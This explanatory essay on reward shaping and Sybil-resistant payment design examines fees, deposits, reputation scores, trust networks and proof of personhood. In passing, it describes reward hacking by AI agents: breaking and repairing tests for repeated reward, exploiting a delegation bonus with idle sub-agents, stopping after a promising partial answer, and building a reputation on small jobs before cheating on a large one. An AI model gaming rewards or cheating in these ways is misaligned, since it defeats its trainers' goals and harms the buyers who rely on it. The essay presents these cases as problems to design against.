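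*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that individual steps can still earn a positive reward, even in a loop. Suppose *γ* is 0.9 and every situation in a loop has a potential of −10. Each step in the loop then earns −9 + 10 = 1, while leaving the loop to finish earns 0 + 10 = 10. The total discounted reward is 10 whether the agent finishes at once, takes one more step first (1 + 0.9 × 10), or stays in the loop forever (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …).

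The condition on endings matters for language models, which can usually stop at any point. If an unfinished solution kept a high potential at the end, the model could gain reward by writing a promising beginning and stopping there. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) states the condition for attempts of limited length and notes that the potential does not have to be accurate. A poor process reward model could therefore supply the potentials without changing which strategy is best.

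Ng and colleagues also proved that no other kind of reward for moving between situations is safe for every task. Without discounting, if two routes between the same situations earned different bonuses, then in some task the route with the smaller bonus would be slightly better, and the bonuses would lead the agent to choose the worse one. The total bonus must therefore depend only on the two ends of a route, which makes it a difference in potential.

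Delta looks similar but subtracts in the opposite direction. Its total depends on the score of the first step, and the model writes that step, so the theorem does not cover Delta.

### How far shaping resembles a flat fee

Without discounting, moving from A to C earns the same shaping reward as moving from A to B and then from B to C. Adding more steps doesn't change the total, just as splitting a job doesn't change the total under an additive fee. If a developer rewards a coding agent each time a failing test starts to pass, the agent could collect the reward repeatedly by breaking and repairing the same test. With a shaping reward whose potential is the number of passing tests, breaking a test loses as much reward as repairing it gains, and making a repair in ten small edits earns the same as making it in one.

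However, a fee increases with the amount of work, whereas the shaping rewards for a whole attempt add up to the same amount whatever the agent does. They can guide an agent towards useful work, but the reward for the result still has to make that work worthwhile. They also don't discourage useless steps, which carry no penalty unless the developer adds one for time or computation. The theorem also concerns a single total reward. If agents with different owners each kept the rewards for their own steps, one could gain by repairing tests that another had broken, while the other bore the loss.

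Even when shaping leaves the best strategy unchanged, it may not help a model find that strategy. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) shows that the usefulness of shaping depends on the size of the other rewards and on the values that learning starts with.

Shaping has no effect under some training methods. Moonshot's method generates several attempts at each problem and adjusts the model according to how far each attempt's total reward is above or below their average. All the attempts start from the same prompt, so shaping would change every total by the same amount and leave the differences unchanged. A bonus can encourage delegation under this method only if it favours some attempts over others, and the orchestrator can exploit such a bonus.

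Phasing out the bonus is a reasonable response. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes an earlier method that also shrinks its extra rewards during training, so that by the end they no longer affect which strategy is best. But if the model has already learned to create idle sub-agents, it will have an incentive to stop only if creating them has a downside, such as using up tokens from a shared budget.

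## Making extra identities costly or traceable

Unlike a developer who trains a team of agents, a payer in an open market usually doesn't know who runs the agents it pays. Some rules the payer may want, such as equal grants, cannot be both generous and safe when accounts are free. It can keep such a rule by making each account cost something or reveal its owner.

Douceur's 2002 paper explains why a payer on a network, who sees only messages, can't be sure that different accounts have different owners. The payer can test whether the accounts have separate resources, for instance by giving them all a hard computation at the same moment. But an owner with ten times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can pass as ten participants. If the tests take place at different times, one machine can pass all of them. Asking existing accounts to vouch for new ones doesn't help, because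 false accounts can vouch for one another. *Dissociative Identity* (Hu, Rong and Van Kleek, 2026) states the usual conclusion that Sybil attacks are always possible without a central authority that limits identities.

### How high a fee has to be

Suppose *n* owners share a sum *R* equally by account, and each account costs *c*. An owner with one account receives *R*/*n*, and a second account raises this to 2*R*/(*n* + 1). The second account is therefore not worth opening if

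*c* ≥ 2*R*/(*n* + 1) − *R*/*n* = *R*(*n* − 1)/(*n*(*n* + 1)).

If four owners split $10 equally, the fee must be at least $1.50. Honest owners pay it too, as they do with contest entry fees, so each spends $1.50 to collect $2.50.

A payer who doesn't know how many owners will take part can charge *R*/6, the highest value the formula takes, which is $1.67 for the $10 pool. But at that price, at most six owners can take part without losing money.

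Charging less can leave owners even worse off. If the fee is 10 cents and three rivals have one account each, an owner earns $2.40 with one account and $3.80 with two, so everyone has a reason to add accounts. Mazorra Roig and Della Penna worked out where this stops. An owner keeps adding accounts until the extra share from one more no longer covers the fee. If all *n* owners do this, each ends up with about

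*R*(*n* − 1)/(*cn*²)

accounts. In this example the formula gives 18.75, and in equilibrium each owner picks 18 or 19 at random. Together the four owners spend about $7.50 of the $10 on fees and keep about 63 cents each. Four owners with one account each would have kept $2.40.

Multiplying the number of accounts by the fee gives a total cost of *R*(*n* − 1)/*n*, which does not depend on the fee. At one cent per account, the owners would open about 750 accounts and still spend $7.50. A hundred owners would spend $9.90 of the $10 on fees.

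At the deterrent fee of $1.50, the four owners spend $6 and keep $4 in total. The safe rule for free accounts, which halves the payment per account each time another account joins, would leave them $5. For ten owners, the fee is the better choice because the corresponding deterrent fee leaves them $1.82 in total, while the halving rule leaves only about 20 cents.

The payer also has to charge the fee for every pool, because an owner who pays $1.50 once and uses the extra account in a hundred pools pays only 1.5 cents per pool. A single registration fee is more useful against owners who open an account, cheat with it and abandon it.

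### Where the money goes

The payer can destroy the fees, which blockchain systems call burning. Four honest owners would then lose $6 of their $10, and nobody would benefit. If the payer keeps the fees, the money isn't wasted, but the payer has little reason to look for false accounts because it earns $1.50 from each one. A payer that runs its own agents can also give them extra accounts at no net cost, because it pays the fees to itself.

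Returning the fees to the participants removes the deterrent. Suppose the payer adds all fees to the pool. Four accounts then share $16, so an owner with one account receives $4 and keeps $2.50 after the $1.50 fee. If that owner opens a second account, five accounts share $17.50, and the owner receives $7 and keeps $4 after paying $3 in fees. The owner would have earned the same amounts with no fee.

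A deposit costs an honest owner only the use of the money. At 5% interest, leaving $100 with the payer for a month costs 42 cents. A deposit that always comes back therefore hardly deters anyone, and it would take $360 per account to match a monthly fee of $1.50. Deposits work better if the payer can detect some false accounts and keep their money. As with penalties for false claims, a payer that catches one in ten false accounts needs a deposit of ten times the gain, or $15 for a gain of $1.50.

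### Penalties that owners can reduce by splitting

Deposits create a new opportunity for splitting, because the owner decides how much money to put behind each account. *On Sybil-proofness in Restaking Networks* (Chitra, Penna and Schneider, 2025) studies this in blockchain networks such as EigenLayer, on Ethereum. Operators in these networks put up cryptocurrency, called stake, as a guarantee to several services at once, and the network confiscates some or all of it if they attack a service.

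Suppose an attack requires 100 ETH, Ethereum's currency, and one operator has 200. If the operator attacks from a single account holding all 200 and the network confiscates that account's balance, it loses 200. If it first splits the money evenly between two accounts and attacks from only one, it loses 100.

The network could confiscate only as much stake as the attack needed. One such rule calculates how far the attackers' total stake exceeds the requirement and lets each attacking account keep that excess. If an attack requires 100 ETH, an operator that attacks with 120 ETH in one account keeps 20 and loses 100, the same amount it would lose by attacking with only 100. But if it splits the 120 ETH equally among four accounts, each account keeps 20 and loses 10, so the operator loses only 40 in total.

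Another rule takes the same percentage of every attacking account's stake, so an operator loses the same amount however it divides its stake among attacking accounts. But an operator that attacks two services at once can sometimes gain by keeping part of its stake out of the attack, if one service is more profitable to attack than the other.

Chitra and colleagues proved that no rule can prevent both manipulations in every case if it meets three conditions. Dividing stake among accounts that behave identically must not change the total penalty, the attackers must not keep more stake than an attack needs, and no account may lose more than its stake or make money from the penalty. Letting services approve operators in advance doesn't remove this conflict.

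A marketplace for agents may face an easier problem than a network of services with shared guarantees. If an account can gain at most $50 by cheating and the payer always detects it, a $50 deposit on every account makes cheating unprofitable, however many accounts the owner has. The payer should therefore base the deposit on the harm one account can do, because it may be unable to seize the owner's other assets.

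### Reputation scores and false reviewers

A good record can act as a deposit too, since it takes time to build and an owner who cheats may lose it. But owners can fake a good record with false reviewers. Cheng and Friedman proved in 2005 that no nontrivial symmetric reputation score is Sybil-proof. A symmetric score depends only on the pattern of ratings between accounts, not on which accounts they are. Xia and Wang note in *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?* (2026) that the result covers scores like PageRank, which ranks web pages by the links between them.

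An attacker could copy the whole network with false accounts that rate one another exactly as the originals do. A symmetric score must rank each copy equal to its original, so one of the attacker's accounts would tie for first place.

One defence is to measure trust from the position of a particular user, or from a few accounts known to be honest. A replica with no links to that user or those accounts then earns no trust. In *Sybil-proof Accounting Mechanisms with Transitive Trust*, Seuken and Parkes (2014) asked how much such a system can achieve when agents do unpaid work for one another, as in file-sharing networks. The agents report who worked for whom, and nobody can verify the reports. Most pairs of agents have never met, so the system is useful only if trust can pass through intermediaries.

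Suppose agent J does 10 units of work for agent I, then invents three accounts and reports that each did 10 units of work for J. If agent I trusts everyone J recommends, the false accounts can all collect work from agent I, and J can keep inventing more. Seuken and Parkes proved that, under mild conditions, this attack is always possible in a system where agents never gain by misreporting and a trusted agent can pass its full standing to any number of others.

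They also found a remedy for the unlimited version. I keeps track of the trust J has earned and reduces it whenever an agent J recommended uses it up. J can then no longer benefit forever from its 10 units of work, but it can still gain a little because a false account can receive some work without lowering J's score. This gain is unavoidable if trust can pass to even one recommended agent and agents never benefit from misreporting. Lowering J's score whenever its recommended agents receive work would remove the gain but give J a reason to misreport.

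Money avoids the dilemma when payment and work can be exchanged at the same time, because an owner has to fund its false accounts before they can buy anything. Credit networks also avoid it. Their members promise to cover the debts of those they vouch for, so an owner who vouches for its own false account has to pay that account's debts.

### Limiting how much buyers can lose

*AgentValve*, a 2026 design for markets in which agents buy services from one another, limits how much honest buyers can lose to false accounts rather than trying to identify those accounts. Each link in its network has a capacity, which is the number of dollars one agent trusts another with. A payment goes through only if the links between buyer and seller have enough unused capacity.

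Suppose honest agents A and C each trust B with up to $10. B's owner also runs four false sellers and sets the limits between its own accounts at $1,000. Any payment from an honest agent to this group has to go through A's or C's link to B, so honest agents can never have more than $20 at risk at one time, even if B's owner adds thousands of accounts.

If A pays one of the false sellers $8, the system reserves $8 of A's link, leaving only $2 for other payments. If A reports bad service, the system permanently removes that $8 of capacity. If A reports good service, the capacity becomes available again and A also gains a direct $8 link to the seller. The limit for the whole group then rises from $20 to $28, so an owner can serve customers well for a while and cheat them later. If buyers don't notice the cheating before the reporting deadline, the system frees the capacity and the owner can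 cheat again, so the $20 limits losses at any one moment but not the total over time.

New sellers can buy a first link from designated honest accounts for $1 in fees per dollar of trust, as long as those accounts have trust left to grant. Because the rate is flat, fifty false sellers that pay $1 each get no more trust in total than one seller that pays $50. The system can burn the fee so that no one recovers it.

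Dishonest buyers can also destroy capacity between honest agents by falsely reporting bad service. The design limits this damage to *H* − 1 times what they have paid honest agents, where *H* is the maximum number of links in a route. If routes can have up to six links, buyers who have paid honest agents $10 can destroy at most $50 of capacity. A buyer can also tie up capacity temporarily by making a payment and withholding its report until the deadline.

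The researchers tested a prototype on a local copy of the Ethereum software, using a network of 1,055 participants derived from real transfers. Adding up to 10,000 false identities left the amount at risk unchanged. Under a policy that trusted sellers according to their number of good ratings, the amount at risk grew in proportion to the number of false identities. Both results follow from how the two systems calculate trust, so they mainly confirm that the prototype works as designed.

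The tests provide more evidence about the burden on honest buyers. In the network based on real transfers, 44% of the test payments could not be carried by any combination of routes, and only half went through even with generous limits on routes. In simulated networks with more links, nearly all payments went through when the system could split each one between two routes. Processing a common payment on Ethereum costs 4 to 21 cents, which is a lot in a market where Ramji and colleagues found an average payment of about nine cents.

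### Whether a bad record hurts an agent

Reputation deters cheating only if someone minds losing it. Hu and colleagues argue that reputation works on people because they keep the same body, remember being punished and dislike it, and that language-model agents lack these traits. An operator can replace an agent's model, instructions or memory while its name and rating stay the same. A bad rating does not change the model's parameters, and the operator can replace a badly rated agent with a new copy within seconds.

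Hu and colleagues also describe how an agent could earn a good record from many small jobs and then cheat on a large one. A human seller might need months to build such a record, but an agent could do it in hours. They cite a 2001 result by Friedman and Resnick that a market where new names are free must either treat newcomers harshly or let cheats start again under new ones.

Xia and Wang tested a related manipulation on records from 14 real agents. Their software chose an agent for each task partly by its success at related skills, because records for any one skill were sparse. An attacker with an easily earned perfect record in one skill, and no record in the skill the tasks required, could win them with a single fabricated result. This raised the loss of competence from 0 to 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1. The problem was smaller, but remained, when the software counted related skills only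 for agents with some record in the required skill.

One reply to Hu and colleagues is that reputation only has to discipline the agent's owner. They accept that this works while an agent has an identifiable operator, but they expect long chains of delegation to blur responsibility and some agents to have no human owner. For payment rules, the reply is mostly convincing because somebody still collects the earnings. An owner whose agent earns $1,000 a month because of its rating has a reason to protect that rating, regardless of what the agent remembers.

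Hu and colleagues' argument is stronger as a warning that a rating does little to predict how an agent will behave after its owner has changed the model. They would tie each identity to an exact configuration and reset its reputation when the configuration changes. They would also monitor agents as they work and stop those that break the rules. Resets would also penalise honest owners who upgrade their agents.

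### Finding out who owns an account

A payer who can link accounts to owners can pay per owner, and false accounts then bring nothing. The main ways to do this differ in what they reveal and whom they keep out:

| Method | What it stops | What it misses | Privacy and entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open registry | Secret changes to an account's recorded history | Owners with several wallets; a new model behind an old name | Requires little personal data and admits almost anyone |
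| Verified account | Several accounts under one legal name | Shell companies; rented accounts | The platform holds identity documents and excludes people without them |
| Proof of personhood | Accounts with no person behind them | People who hand over their accounts; firms that use their employees' accounts | May require body scans or regular tests |
| Operator attestation | Owners who deny that an agent is theirs | Owners who sign under several names; careless issuers | Need not make the owner's name public, but requires an issuer that others trust |

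Open registries are already in use. The ERC-8004 contracts have been running on Ethereum since January 2026, and *AgentValve* cites a count of more than 550,000 agent identities in blockchain-based markets by October. But an owner can register from several wallets, and the feedback records are weak evidence because more than 98% contain neither proof of payment nor a link to a task, according to figures from Xiong and colleagues cited in *AgentValve*. Xia and colleagues found that only two of the 13 Ethereum standards written specifically for AI agents had been finalized, although developers often use drafts.

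To verify an account, a platform checks a passport, bank account or company registration, much as banks do under "know your customer" rules. This stops an owner from registering twice under the same name, but it stops the shell-company attack that Lee and colleagues described only if the platform also finds out who ultimately owns each company. That takes more documents and time, and large firms can manage this more easily than a person with one agent.

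Operator attestation links an agent to its owner through the agent's own credentials. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a responsible human sign a time-limited authorisation for each agent. The design adds a fingerprint of the model and a record of its behaviour, so that others can detect a swapped model. The signature makes it hard for the owner to disown the agent later. To prevent identity splitting, however, an issuer must also check that two signatures come from two different people.

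### What happened when a network verified people

Proof of personhood gives each person one account. A verified person can still run a thousand agents behind that account, but this is harmless if the payer counts owners rather than agents. The best-documented trial is Idena, a blockchain launched in August 2019 to give each person one vote and one reward. *Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman) follows Idena until May 2022. Nikulin is one of Idena's founders, which makes the paper's account of its failure more credible.

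Every one to three weeks, Idena required all participants to solve six picture puzzles within two minutes. Everyone took the test at the same time, as Douceur's argument requires, so one person could rarely pass it for more than one account. To discourage people from selling accounts, Idena locked 20% of each account's earnings and cancelled the account's verified status if anyone withdrew that money. A seller who still had the key could therefore take the money and leave the buyer with a worthless account.

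These defences stopped bots from creating false accounts during the period, although current AI models would probably solve the puzzles. The system failed because real people passed the test and then gave others control of their accounts. At best, operators whom Ohlhaver and colleagues call "puppeteers" paid participants to take the test regularly and hand over their keys. Each account earned only $2 to $14 in rewards every few weeks.

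By May 2022, 23 entities, less than 0.6% of all entities in the Idena network, controlled at least 40% of the accounts and the distribution of about 48% of the rewards. Three of them controlled about 19% of the accounts. Some groups of accounts were genuine cooperatives, but the public record did not show which. Idena then began to tie rewards partly to the money locked in each account.

Stronger identity tests would not have solved this problem. Worldcoin, another personhood project, scans people's irises instead of relying on puzzles that AI may learn to solve. But people can rent out iris-verified accounts just as easily as puzzle-verified ones, and they cannot replace their irises if the scans leak.

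Renting extra accounts costs money, so the formula for fees applies again. If four owners share a pool divided equally among accounts, a second account gains its owner 15% of the pool. At a rent of $2, a second account is therefore profitable once the pool exceeds about $13. Unlike an ordinary fee, the rent falls only on owners who want more than one account, while honest owners only have to prove who they are.
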